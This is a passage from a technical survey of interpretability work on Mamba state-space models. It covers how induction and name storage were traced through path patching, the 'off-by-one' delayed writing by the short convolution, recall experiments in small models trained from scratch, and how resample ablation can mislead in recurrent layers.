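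### Replications and later work

The literature of 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no replication of these searches and no other run of EAP or ACDC on Mamba, Mamba-2 or a hybrid model that combines Mamba layers with attention. In its review of related work, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* credits positional EAP on Mamba to Ensign and Garriga-Alonso and mentions no later use. The edge sets therefore come from one workshop paper about one model. Lack of code or hardware is unlikely to explain the absence of replications, since the code is public and the experiments ran on a single workstation graphics card, an RTX A6000.

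Developers of circuit-discovery tools still have good reason to start with GPT-2 small, because the types of heads it uses for IOI are already known. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that includes EAP and ACDC, checks its implementations by comparing the heads they find on IOI with those known types. A Mamba version would have no equivalent list to check against.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, broke down the parameters of Mamba-130M and found a sharp rise in entropy at layer 20, which they interpret as a bottleneck. That model has 24 layers, so layer 20 is at nearly the same relative depth as layer 39 of 48. The similarity may be a coincidence, because they used general text and a different measure, and didn't search for an IOI circuit.

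The closest later work is a blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, which traces a circuit in a four-layer Mamba trained on simple stories. It uses transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in layer 1 pushes the model towards "hungry" after the prompt "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so". The post traces that feature back to one channel of layer 0, which carries information from the word "eat".

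This method fills a gap in the IOI graph by tracing information through the hidden state from one token to another, using a calculation of how much each earlier token contributes to the SSM's output. The evidence for the path is weaker than the evidence for the feature. Artificially activating the feature shifted the model's predictions towards food, but the post describes no experiment that ablates the channel in layer 0. The method also treats the short convolution as if it only rescaled each token's features, so it would miss the one-token shift in layer 39, the best-supported mechanism in mamba-370m's IOI circuit.

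## Path patching of induction in Mamba-130M

The positional graph for mamba-370m has no edges between tokens, so it can't show which earlier token a layer retrieves from its hidden state. In October 2024, *Towards Universality* traced a connection between tokens by hand in a smaller model, mamba-130m, on induction instead of IOI. The model has 24 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University did this work to find out whether Mamba and transformers arrive at similar mechanisms.

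### Adapting path patching to hidden states

Path patching takes three forward passes. The first two run the clean and corrupted prompts and store their activations. In the third, researchers insert a corrupted activation at the start of the paths they want to test and recompute only the activations along those paths, keeping all others at their clean values.

Consider the sequence

*lamp river seven cloud … lamp*

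where the model should predict "river". Here A is "lamp", B is "river", and "seven" is the token after B. One corrupted version replaces "river" with another token, and a second version replaces the first "lamp" but leaves the last one alone.

The team first replaced one layer's hidden state at the token just before the second A. This swaps everything the layer has stored from earlier tokens, while the second A still enters the layer unchanged. The swap could affect the output by any route except through the hidden states of other layers. Without that restriction, a layer might score highly only because it changed what another layer stored.

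The restriction also means that a low score doesn't show a layer is unimportant. The test finds layers that deliver B to the output from their own hidden state. A layer that only prepares information for another layer's hidden state would score near zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without it.

### Layer 17 remembers B

The team used 128 random sequences for each condition and placed the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart. They recorded the average change in the logit of B. A negative number means the patch made B less likely. The three layers with the largest drops were as follows.

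| Distance between the As | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 |
| 16 | −0.54 | −8.09 | −1.81 |
| 32 | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 |
| 64 | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 |
| 128 | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 |

A drop of 8.09 logits divides the odds of B by about 3,300 relative to any token whose logit stays the same. Layer 17 has a large effect at every distance, with no trend, so it seems to hold B about as well over 128 tokens as over 8.

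*Towards Universality* describes layer 20 as having a weaker effect and the other layers as mostly irrelevant. This description fits the short distances, but at 64 and 128 tokens layer 12 has a larger effect than layer 20. I still trust the layer 20 result more, because its effect has the same sign at all five distances and shrinks steadily, whereas layer 12's effect changes sign.

No other layer lowers the logit by more than 0.5, though patching layer 15 raises it by 1.32 at a distance of 32. The paper gives no measure of spread, so effects of one or two logits are hard to interpret. The team followed up only layer 17. Layer 20, where Mohan and colleagues found a bottleneck in the same model, produces the second-largest drop here, far smaller than the largest.

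The score tracks only the logit of B, so a patch that lowered every logit equally would look damaging without changing the prediction. This is unlikely to fully explain the results, because the effects of the later patches depend sharply on the token position.

### Where A and B enter the layer

The second step was to find when layer 17 stores B. The layer's hidden state before the second A depends on the SSM's input at every earlier token, so the team corrupted that input at one token at a time. Only the token after B mattered. The effect was at most 0.01 logits at B itself and at most about 0.5 at the two positions after "seven".

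The third step examined the short convolution, one stage earlier. At the token after B, the filter can read that token and the three before it, which are B, A and the token preceding A. The team corrupted each of these inputs separately, letting the change reach the hidden state only through the SSM's input at the token after B. They did this once with B changed and once with the first A changed.

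| Distance | SSM input at the token after B (B changed) | Convolution input at B (B changed) | Convolution input at A (A changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −9.69 | −9.11 | −8.27 |
| 16 | −11.25 | −15.17 | −9.44 |
| 32 | −16.84 | −13.95 | −11.35 |
| 64 | −10.64 | −13.71 | −9.07 |
| 128 | −9.13 | −9.50 | −8.96 |

The convolution therefore takes B from one token back and A from two tokens back. Layer 17's own convolution does nearly all of the work of moving A and B between positions, although earlier layers may still process each token in place. If an earlier layer had copied A into the residual stream at B, or both tokens to the position after B, and layer 17 had read the copies, corrupting the convolution's input at those positions should have damaged the answer. With A changed, corrupting the input at B moved the logit by between −1.50 and +0.72, at most about a sixth of the effect at A's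 own position. Corrupting the input at the token after B never moved it by more than 0.3, whichever token had changed.

The first two columns of results also give a rough idea of the noise. They should nearly agree, because B is the main difference among the convolution's inputs when B has changed, but they differ by up to 3.9 logits. Sampling could explain this if the team drew new random sequences for each experiment. Interactions between the patched inputs could also explain it. Either way, differences of a few logits between these large effects mean little, and the result depends on the contrast between roughly −9 and roughly 0.

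### The mechanism

In the example sequence, the steps fit together like this:

1. At "seven", layer 17's convolution combines "river" from one token back with "lamp" from two tokens back.
2. The SSM writes the combination into the hidden state.
3. The hidden state keeps it until "lamp" appears again.
4. At the second "lamp", the layer reads out "river" and adds it to the residual stream, which raises the logit of "river".

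The patches support the first three steps directly. The fourth needs more inference, because none of the experiments corrupts the second A. In the notation used earlier, let $s$ be the token after B and $t$ the second A. For the second "lamp" to retrieve "river" rather than another stored token, the reading vector $C_t$ has to match something in the writing vector $\bar{B}_s$ that identifies "lamp", while the input $x_s$ carries "river". *Towards Universality* describes the stored information in this key-value format, with A as the key and B as the value. But the patches replace the whole SSM input, which determines both $\bar{B}_s$ and $x_s$, so they don't separate the key from the value.

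Changing the first A gives some indirect evidence of matching. The layer still stores "river", but with a different token before it, and the second "lamp" no longer retrieves it. However, the new token might instead disrupt the write, for instance by changing the step size. Changing both As to the same new token would help to settle this, because the prediction of B should recover if the layer matches keys. The team doesn't report that test.

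Transformers also perform induction by joining A to B and looking the pair up later, but they need two attention heads in different layers. Layer 17 performs both steps because its convolution comes before its SSM. This explains, at least in this model, how Mamba links B to the A before it, which Gu and Dao's induction results left open.

### Off-by-one writing

Oddly, layer 17 stores the pair of A and B one token after B. It could store the pair at B's own position, where the convolution can already read B as the current token and A as the previous one. *Towards Universality* calls this delayed writing the off-by-one motif.

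The paper's wording has caused some confusion about which position this is. In the October 2024 version, the discussion of the delay places the merging of information at B, while the tables and the description of the experiments place it at the token after B. The ICLR 2025 version corrects the discussion to match the tables, whose numbers are unchanged. One error remains in the appendix, where the text introducing the convolution results with B changed points to the table for A changed. A reader who followed it would conclude that B's information comes from A's position.

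Induction doesn't require the delay. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified one-layer Mamba to recall values from a list of key-value pairs. Its convolution joined each key to its value at the value's own position. The model achieved nearly perfect recall, but failed completely without the convolution. However, the convolution's filter was only two tokens wide, so it couldn't reach the key from one token after the value, and the model couldn't have learned the delayed version. The result therefore doesn't explain why mamba-130m uses the delayed version instead of the immediate one.

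The OpenMOSS team doesn't know the reason either. The delay may give each role its own convolution slice: the current token for the query, the previous token for the value and the one before that for the key. In the immediate version, the current-token slice has to serve as both the value and the query. But this explanation is only a guess. Every channel has its own filter, so a layer could also separate the roles by channel.

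### The same delay in IOI

The team also ran a smaller test on IOI, using two-name prompts such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to". They corrupted the prompts by replacing both names. They patched the SSM's input at every layer and token, blocked the effect from passing through other layers' SSMs, and recorded how the two names' logits changed.

Patches changed the logits only at the token immediately after a name. The paper, which calls this an early investigation, shows the result in a heat map for one prompt template but doesn't include a table of values or follow up on individual layers.

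This agrees with the result of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso for mamba-370m, where layer 39's convolution shifts names by one token. Two groups therefore found the delay in two sizes of Mamba, using different patches. However, the smaller model's IOI test only locates the token at which a name enters the hidden state. It doesn't show whether the layer's own convolution shifted the name or an earlier layer had already copied it. The induction experiments do distinguish the two, because they also patch the convolution's inputs. The two-name prompts, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose to avoid, are another reason for caution.

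### What the comparison with transformers rests on

The evidence for the induction circuit comes from one model run on random sequences, where it can't use grammar or meaning to predict B. Other layers may contribute more on ordinary text, where the model can use both. The ICLR version adds experiments on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, but these compare its features with a transformer's and don't test for the induction circuit.

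The team also chose the paths by hand, following the strongest result at each step. This finds one route efficiently but leaves the smaller effects of layers 12 and 20 unexplained. They didn't test whether the route through layer 17 is enough for induction when the rest of the model is corrupted, so the route is well supported but may be only part of a circuit in the sense used for IOI.

An automated search could look for the other routes if its graph had hidden-state edges between tokens. With the As 128 tokens apart, the graph would have about 198,000 such edges over the 24 layers.

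*Towards Universality* concludes that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm, but it has much stronger quantitative evidence for its other claim, that they learn similar features. The team used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of features, and matched each feature of Pythia-160M with the most similar one in mamba-130m. The average correlation was 0.681, close to the 0.725 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. The paper reports no comparable score for the circuits. The team acknowledges this gap and suggests measuring their similarity with automated circuit discovery of the kind Conmy and colleagues developed for transformers.

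## The short convolution in place of previous-token heads, tested in models trained from scratch

In mamba-130m, the short convolution appears to take the place of a transformer's previous-token head. We can't tell from a pretrained model how much depends on the convolution, because we don't know what the model would have learned without it. Several groups have therefore trained small models from scratch on recall tasks, and some changed or removed the convolution before training.

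### How one layer can do both steps

In the sequence A B C … A, a one-layer transformer's representation of B doesn't include the fact that A came before it. The second A can match the first A, but copying from there gives A again. A Mamba layer's convolution can add information about the preceding A at B before the SSM stores anything.

Suppose that some channels have filters that pass on only the token two places back, others only the previous token, and the rest only the current one. At C in the sequence A B C A, the convolution's output then holds A, B and C in separate channels. Suppose also that the SSM computes its writing vector from the token two back, its stored value from the previous token, and its reading vector from the current token. If the tokens' vectors are at right angles and the hidden state doesn't decay, the layer processes the sequence as follows.

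| Current token | Two back | Previous | Pair written | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | none | nothing |
| B | – | A | none | nothing |
| C | A | B | B, under the key A | nothing |
| A | B | C | C, under the key B | B |

The second A retrieves whatever the hidden state holds under the key A, which is B. With $x_t$ as the vector for token $t$, the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} x_{s-1}\,\langle x_{s-2},\, x_t\rangle.$$

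The inner product is 1 if the token two places before $s$ is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise.

This example uses off-by-one writing, as mamba-130m does. Koren and colleagues construct the version without the delay,

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} x_{s}\,\langle x_{s-1},\, x_t\rangle,$$

which stores B at its own position and needs a filter only two tokens wide. They prove that it recalls every pair perfectly if the model's width and the state size both equal the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Practical models are far narrower, so their token vectors are only roughly at right angles, and each stored pair adds some noise to the output.

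To check whether training produces this solution, Koren and colleagues combined the weights of a trained linear Mamba into two matrices. One compares stored keys with the query, and the other carries stored values to the output. Nearly all the weight was where the construction predicts. The linear model has no gating, nonlinearities or decay of the hidden state, so this is only partial evidence about full Mamba.

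*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) combined a short memory with a long one before Mamba, after finding that the state space models (SSMs) of the time were poor at recalling and comparing tokens. Its H3 layer contains one SSM that shifts its contents along by one place per token, which amounts to a short convolution, and another that can hold information for the whole sequence. The layer uses multiplication to let a value into the long memory only if the token before it was the right key. On a recall task with ten different tokens, a two-layer H3 scored 99.8%, against 86.0% for S4D, an earlier SSM.

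### Which position holds the key

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, a paper they have since revised, used patching to compare how seven architectures solve associative recall. In this task, the model reads a list of key–value pairs and then a query, as in

*A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C*

where the answer is 3. Their sequences had 32 pairs and a divider token before the query. The keys and values came from separate sets totalling 8,192 tokens, and all pairings were equally likely, so memorizing common pairs wouldn't help.

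The two-layer models were trained on 100,032 sequences and had widths of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Learning rates ranged from 0.00003 to 0.03, and the best model at each width was analysed. The main score was the probability the model gave to the right answer, called its likelihood.

To find the mechanism, they corrupted the key in the list that matched the query, then restored the clean activation at one position in the input to the second layer. This is the opposite direction from resample ablation. The result depends on what the first layer has already done:

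- If restoring the *value* position recovers the answer, the first layer has already copied the key there, as a previous-token head would. Arora and colleagues call this induction.
- If restoring the *query* position recovers it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. They call this direct retrieval.
- If restoring the *key* position recovers it, the second layer does the direct retrieval.

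The table gives the likelihoods at width 256, in per cent. The Based model combines short-convolution layers with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. DeltaNet and Hyena are other alternatives to the transformer.

| Model | Clean | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
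| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Attention and Based store the key at the value, whereas Mamba appears to retrieve the answer directly at the query. The only exception among the Mamba models that learned the task was the one with width 32, where restoring the key position brought the likelihood back to 70.9%, compared with a clean value of 74.4%. H3 never exceeded 2% on this much larger task, even though Fu and colleagues designed it for recall.

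Arora and colleagues trained one-layer models and confirmed that Mamba needs only one layer. At width 256, Mamba was 96.25% accurate with one layer and 91.25% accurate with two, while one-layer attention failed.

Two-layer Mamba's errors at this width probably come from training and not from a lack of memory. For a simplified one-layer Mamba, Koren and colleagues predict an accuracy of about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

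where $N$ is the number of state values per channel, $D$ the model's width, $N_f$ the number of pairs, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With Mamba's usual $N = 16$ and the other values from this experiment, the expression in brackets is about $9.2 - 4.2 = 5.0$, which gives an accuracy of almost exactly 100%. The formula is only a rough guide to the full model, but it fits with the better result from a single layer.

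### Narrowing or removing the convolution

Mamba's convolution filter normally spans four tokens. Arora and colleagues also trained models with filters three, two and one tokens wide, and models with no convolution. Mamba's likelihood stayed near zero with no convolution or with a one-token filter, which can only rescale the current token. With a two-token filter, which also includes the previous token, the model learned the task.

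This experiment uses the narrower filter throughout training, so it shows that training didn't find another solution, whereas patching shows what an already trained model relies on. Based also failed when its short convolution was replaced with a long one.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, got a very different result. Their one-layer Mamba scored 99% with the convolution and 98% without it on a version of the task with several queries per sequence and a vocabulary of the same size.

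The disagreement may be due to differences in training. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect in a narrow range, so they searched that range closely. They also trained for 50 epochs, while Arora and colleagues trained for 16. Their roughly 200 models per experiment covered seven architectures and five widths, which leaves about six learning rates for each combination, spread over a thousandfold range. A search that coarse could miss the right rate for Mamba without a convolution. If it did, the convolution makes recall much easier to learn, but the layer can learn recall without it.

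Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute Mamba's performance to the SSM, but they don't show how the SSM links neighbouring tokens by itself. It might do so through the step size. When token B follows token A, the layer multiplies what its hidden state holds from A by $\bar{A}_t$, which depends on B through the step size. What remains of A could therefore carry some information about B. Nobody appears to have tested this.

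Koren and colleagues' simplified model fails without a convolution, but that doesn't show that full Mamba would too. The simplified model has no decay, so without a convolution its hidden state is a plain sum over tokens, which is the same in any order. It therefore can't store which value belonged to which key, whereas full Mamba might be able to.

### Inside the layer

Restoring activations between layers can't show what the convolution does inside Mamba's first layer. In Based, the short convolution is a separate layer whose output enters the residual stream, so restoring the value position recovers the answer. In Mamba, the convolution feeds the SSM within the same layer, and the result reaches the query through the hidden state. Much of the difference between "induction" in Based and "direct retrieval" in Mamba therefore comes from where the layer boundaries are.

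Arora and colleagues next restored the convolution's output at individual positions, averaging over 64 sequences. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the *next* key, the token after the value. In the tenth, which had width 32, the second layer's convolution carried the key to the value.

In the example sequence, if the query is A, the relevant pair is A 2 and the next key is C. Restoring the convolution's output at C recovers the answer. The filter at C can read 2 from one position back and A from two positions back.

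Arora and colleagues therefore concluded that Mamba does perform induction, with the convolution making the association and the SSM retrieving it. Their evidence is stronger for the key than for the value, because they corrupted only the key. They inferred that the convolution also moves the value to the next key. *Towards Universality* tested both the key and the value in mamba-130m by corrupting A and B separately.

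The models with a filter two tokens wide must work differently, because at the next key the filter reaches the preceding value but not that value's key. These models most likely join each key to its value at the value's position, as in Koren and colleagues' construction.

### When key and value are not neighbours

A filter that looks back a fixed distance suits a list in which every value directly follows its key, but language is less regular. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer, "John", isn't next to "chicken". They designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to test this kind of link.

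In this task, a random grammar generates each sequence. Every rule replaces a symbol with a string whose last symbol is the parent of the others. Suppose that one rule turns S into "X b p" and another turns X into "c d q". The resulting sequence is

*c d q b p*

Here q is the parent of c and d, and p is the parent of b and q. The model receives the sequence, a divider and one symbol, and must output that symbol's parent. The parent q comes right after d but is two tokens away from c. With larger trees, a symbol can be much further from its parent.

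Arora and colleagues used one grammar for all models, with 20 possible tokens and at most five symbols on the right-hand side of a rule. If a token occurred more than once, the query referred to its last occurrence. They also sampled parents with many children less often, so that models would gain less by guessing common parents.

Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. The patching results mostly resembled those for associative recall. Restoring the value position, which is the parent in this task, worked for attention and Based, while restoring the key or query position worked for Mamba.

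Mamba still learned the task without the convolution, but less well and by a different method. At width 256 it scored 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Restoring the value position now recovered most of the answer, as it also did with a filter one token wide. The first layer's SSM must therefore have carried information about the child to its parent, where the second layer could use it. Transformers have the same two-layer arrangement, with a previous-token head in place of the first layer's SSM.

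This result shows that Mamba can do induction across two layers without a convolution to link the tokens, but not why the same model failed on associative recall. The variable distances are one difference between the tasks, but the tree task also has a vocabulary about 400 times smaller and a grammar that makes some pairings more likely than others. Both of these could make it easier to learn.

The predictable pairings also let models do part of the task from memory, so their scores stayed well above zero even with the key corrupted. Arora and colleagues therefore trained more models on 80% of the possible query–answer pairs and tested them on the rest. All models did much worse on the unseen pairs, with attention at width 256 falling from 95.6% to 68.1%. H3 beat Mamba on unseen pairs at three of the five widths. The models used largely the same mechanisms on seen and unseen pairs, so the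 patching results don't just reflect memorized answers.

It is unclear how ordinary Mamba handles a child and parent that are far apart in this task. Its four-token convolution can't link them directly, yet patching locates most of the computation in one layer. The SSM may make the longer links, or the model may rely on regularities in the grammar. Arora and colleagues patched inside the layer only for associative recall, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

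### Writing one token late

Arora and colleagues' study is the third to find off-by-one writing in Mamba, after studies of mamba-370m and mamba-130m. Koren and colleagues did not find it in their simplified model.

| Model | Task | Where the information enters the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| mamba-370m | indirect-object identification | one token after each name |
| mamba-130m | induction on random tokens | one token after B |
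| nine of ten small Mamba models | associative recall | one token after the value |
| simplified one-layer Mamba, two-token filter | associative recall | at the value |

The delay also appears in the small models, so it can't depend on pretraining on ordinary text, which these models never saw. In ordinary text, a layer might store a name at the next token because that token is often a word such as "and", which needs little storage of its own. This can't explain the delay in the recall task, where the next token is usually another key that the model also has to remember.

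The delay isn't necessary either, because Arora and colleagues' models learned the task with a filter too narrow for it. But it has almost no disadvantage for the model. Even in the sequence A B A, the layer could write B under A at the second A and retrieve it at the same token, because an SSM updates its state before reading from it. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to avoid the delay, but that doesn't explain why nine out of ten models adopted it.

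None of the three studies explains the preference. One guess is that it gives the key, value and query separate convolution slices. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with filters two and three tokens wide. If separate slices help, the wider filter should make the task easier to learn, and the models that use it should be the ones that write late.

### How far the comparison holds

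The short convolution can fairly be called a replacement for previous-token heads in linking neighbouring tokens. *Test-time regression* (2025) makes a similar comparison and argues that a model needs only one short convolution to recall the token that followed a key.

The best evidence comes from adding a convolution to attention. A one-layer transformer scored 2% on Okpekpe and Orvieto's recall task, and 99% once they added a convolution before the query, key and value projections. A convolution on the keys alone was enough, while one on the queries alone left the score at 2%. This is the expected result if the convolution replaces a previous-token head, because the key at B has to contain A for the query at the second A to match it.

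A convolution on the values alone also raised the score to 99%, which is harder to explain. If the filter covers only the current and earlier tokens, the value at the first A contains A and the token before it, but not B. Okpekpe and Orvieto don't explain how the model finds the answer in this case.

A short convolution isn't enough by itself for associative recall. Hyena has one too, and its likelihood on the task never exceeded 30%. The layer also needs a way to store many pairs and retrieve the right one.

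A previous-token head adds its output to the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. The convolution's output goes to the SSM in its own layer, and other layers receive only what that SSM passes on. A circuit graph whose nodes are whole layers therefore can't show the link between two neighbouring tokens.

The convolution also has a fixed reach, though stacking layers extends it. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) puts the combined reach of a 48-layer Mamba-2 at 4 × 48 = 192 tokens, but this counts the current token again at every layer. Each filter adds only three earlier tokens, so the stack reaches back 3 × 48 = 144. In principle, information could travel that far without using any hidden state, but each layer's filter would have to move it by a fixed number of places. The convolution cannot link a symbol to its parent when the distance between them is unknown, which the SSM learned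 to do in the tree task.

In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) identify another drawback of the convolution. It weights positions differently, so reordering the same tokens changes the output. They gave models several arrangements of three numbers, followed by one of these arrangements reversed, and asked which one it matched. Filler tokens put the reversed arrangement too far from the others for the convolution to span both. Mamba got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones, while a transformer solved the task.

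Mamba succeeded after Chen and colleagues gave the SSM a direct connection to the convolution's input and added position embeddings, which label each token with its place in the sequence. They attribute the earlier failure to the convolution rather than the SSM. However, they didn't test the direct connection separately in this comparison, so the position embeddings might account for some of the improvement. A convolution can also keep tokens separate in principle. In Koren and colleagues' construction, half the channels pass on the current token unchanged and the other half pass on the previous one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, though, training didn't produce a solution that worked on new examples.

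## What a resample ablation changes in a recurrent model

The evidence that layer 39 stores names and layer 17 stores induction pairs comes almost entirely from replacing activations in a trained model. Corrupting one token's key and value in a transformer leaves the other tokens' values unchanged, but corrupting a token in Mamba can also change how much the layer retains of every earlier token. If performance drops after a patch, the cause may therefore not be the loss of the information the researcher meant to remove.

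### One corrupted token can erase earlier ones

Take a single channel with one state number, $A=-1$ and $B=1$:

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta}h_{t-1} + \Delta x_t.$$

Suppose that earlier tokens have left $h_{t-1}=2$ and that the current input is $x_t=1$. With a step size of 0.1, the layer keeps 1.81 of the earlier content and adds 0.10, so the new state is 1.91. If the corrupted token changes the step size to 1, the layer keeps only 0.74 of the earlier content and adds 1.00. Patching the current token alone therefore removes more than half of what the earlier tokens left in the state.

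The state falls only from 1.91 to 1.74, but the share of it that comes from earlier tokens falls from 95% to 42%. A real channel has 16 state numbers, and each token writes to them in its own direction, so this shift would change what a later token reads from the state.

In IOI, corrupting the fourth name could lead to a wrong conclusion about its role. Layer 39 has already stored the first three names before the model reaches the fourth. If the corruption makes the answer worse, the model may have needed the fourth name to rule someone out, or the corrupted input may have erased the stored "Felix".

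#### Patching the four quantities separately

The SSM computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the same input that supplies $x$, so patching the SSM's input changes all four. A researcher can instead let the layer compute them as usual and then replace just one. Suppose the clean values are $\Delta=0.1$ and $B=C=x=1$, and the corrupted values are $\Delta=1$, $B=2$, $C=0.5$ and $x=3$. Without the $D$ term, the output is $C$ times the state.

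| Corrupted quantity | Earlier content kept | Current token adds | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.81 | 0.10 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| $x$ | 1.81 | 0.30 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| $B$ | 1.81 | 0.20 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| $\Delta$ | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| $C$ | 1.81 | 0.10 | 1.91 | 0.95 |
| all four | 0.74 | 6.00 | 6.74 | 3.37 |

Corrupting $x$ changes the value that the token writes to the state, and corrupting $B$ changes where in the state that value goes. Corrupting $C$ leaves the state unchanged and affects only what the layer reads from it at this token. Only corrupting $\Delta$ changes how much earlier content the state keeps. It also changes how strongly the current token writes, but a researcher can patch the two effects separately. Using the corrupted $\Delta$ only for the decay gives a state of $0.74+0.10=0.84$ and directly tests for erasure.

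The effects of the four single patches sum to −0.83, but patching everything at once raises the output by 1.46. The effects don't add up because the model multiplies $\Delta$, $B$ and $x$ together. Separate patches can therefore show which routes matter, but not each route's share of the joint effect.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried to visualize how the step size adds and removes information in layer 39, but didn't find the result very insightful. They don't report patching the four quantities one by one. Work on Mamba-2 suggests that the choice of what to intervene on can matter a lot, since *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* reports much smaller effects from changing $\Delta$ than from silencing the same units' output.

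#### Signs that erasure was small

The published results contain some indirect evidence about erasure. In mamba-130m, layer 17 stores the pair A B at the token after B, but its convolution can still read B at the next two tokens. When the OpenMOSS team corrupted the SSM's input at those two tokens, any change in the step size could have erased the pair that the layer had just stored. *Towards Universality* reports no substantial change there, whereas the same patch at the token where the pair enters significantly lowered the logit of B, so erasure was evidently not a big factor in that experiment.

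For IOI, there is weaker evidence from layer 39 that the name-swapping edit did more than erase the old name. The new name nearly always ended up above the old one, which erasure alone would not explain. The corruptions also replace one name with another, and two names probably produce more similar step sizes than a name and a comma would. I expect the problem to be worst for the fourth and fifth names, which arrive when there is most to erase, and neither piece of evidence covers that case well.

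### What each patch removes and disturbs

The table describes resample ablation at a single token $t$ in one layer of mamba-370m, whose convolution in practice reaches back two tokens.

| Place patched | Clean information removed | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| layer input | everything earlier layers supplied at $t$ | the gate at $t$, and the convolution's output at $t$, $t+1$ and $t+2$ |
| convolution input | the same, except what goes through the skip branch | the same three convolution outputs |
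| one convolution slice | what the layer reads at $t$ from one relative position | all four SSM quantities at $t$ |
| SSM input | everything the convolution brought to $t$ | how much earlier content survives, and what the layer reads at $t$ |
| hidden state after $t$ | everything the layer had stored by then | the match between this layer's memory and the other layers' |
| layer output | what the layer adds to the residual stream at $t$ | the inputs of all later layers at $t$ |

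The first two patches are applied at one token, but they change the step sizes of three tokens through the convolution. If each of those step sizes rose from 0.1 to 1, a value of 2 stored from earlier tokens would shrink to 0.10 instead of 1.48. Patching one slice, or the SSM's input, changes only one step size in the layer.

Only the last patch leaves the layer's own memory unchanged. The layer still stores clean information and can pass it on at a later token, so this patch can be used to find where information leaves a layer but not where it enters.

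#### Gating makes the two directions disagree

The layer's output depends on the SSM's output multiplied by the gate, which complicates comparisons between patches inside the layer. Sharma and colleagues encountered this problem while studying factual recall in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. They replaced the subject of a sentence, changing "Michael Jordan professionally played" to "Pelé professionally played", and then restored clean activations in windows of ten layers.

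At the last token of the subject, restoring whole layer outputs in the early and middle layers did much to recover the right answer, while restoring only the SSM's outputs there did little. But in a second experiment, holding the SSM's outputs at their corrupted values while restoring the residual stream at that token considerably weakened the recovery, so the SSM seems important in this test but not in the first.

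Multiplying the SSM's output by the gate would explain this. If both have to be right, restoring only one achieves little, while corrupting either does damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern for an answer that needs both A and B. A weak result from restoring one part of a Mamba layer is therefore poor evidence that the part doesn't matter.

#### Reading and writing the same vector

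Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that a Mamba block can return its output and the residual stream as separate tensors, with the output not yet added to the stream. Code that saves only the residual tensor therefore saves the stream from one block too early. The relative difference between the two vectors was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.

An experiment that reads one tensor and overwrites the other runs without crashing but compares two different quantities, and the error is largest in the first and last layers. Jiang avoids this by using the same code for every measurement and every patch, which operates on the stream after the block.

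### A hidden state holds every earlier token

Written out in full, and starting from an empty memory, the hidden state is a sum over all the tokens so far:

$$h_t = \sum_{s\le t} (\bar{A}_t\cdots\bar{A}_{s+1})\,\bar{B}_s x_s.$$

Patching the state replaces the whole sum of token contributions. Suppose the clean state is 5, made up of 2 from "Nora" and 3 from "Felix", and the corrupted state is 4. The corrupted state could be $1+3$ or $2+2$. Inserting a 4 has the same effect either way, so we can't tell from the patch which token's contribution mattered.

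If replacing a layer's state after token $t$ damages the answer, the state held information at that point that was used later. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed only one name per prompt, so every difference between the original and replacement states must come from that name. The ablation still doesn't show how information about the name reached the state. An earlier layer might have copied it to several other tokens, and layer 39 might have stored it from those.

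This is why the induction study, after patching layer 17's state, also had to patch the SSM's input and then the convolution's inputs to find which tokens had supplied the information.

The timing of a patch can also hide its effect. Suppose a researcher corrupts the state after "museum" so that it holds the wrong name instead of "Ruth". The next sentence begins with "Ruth", so the layer can store the name again. The model might then still answer correctly, even though it normally relies on the first mention. A state patch with no effect therefore doesn't prove that the state was empty or unused, because a later token in a recurrent model can restore the information that the patch removed.

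### Corrupted memory followed by clean text

When a researcher replaces a hidden state, the model processes clean tokens after a corrupted history. The number of layers the researcher patches determines whether an actual input could produce this situation.

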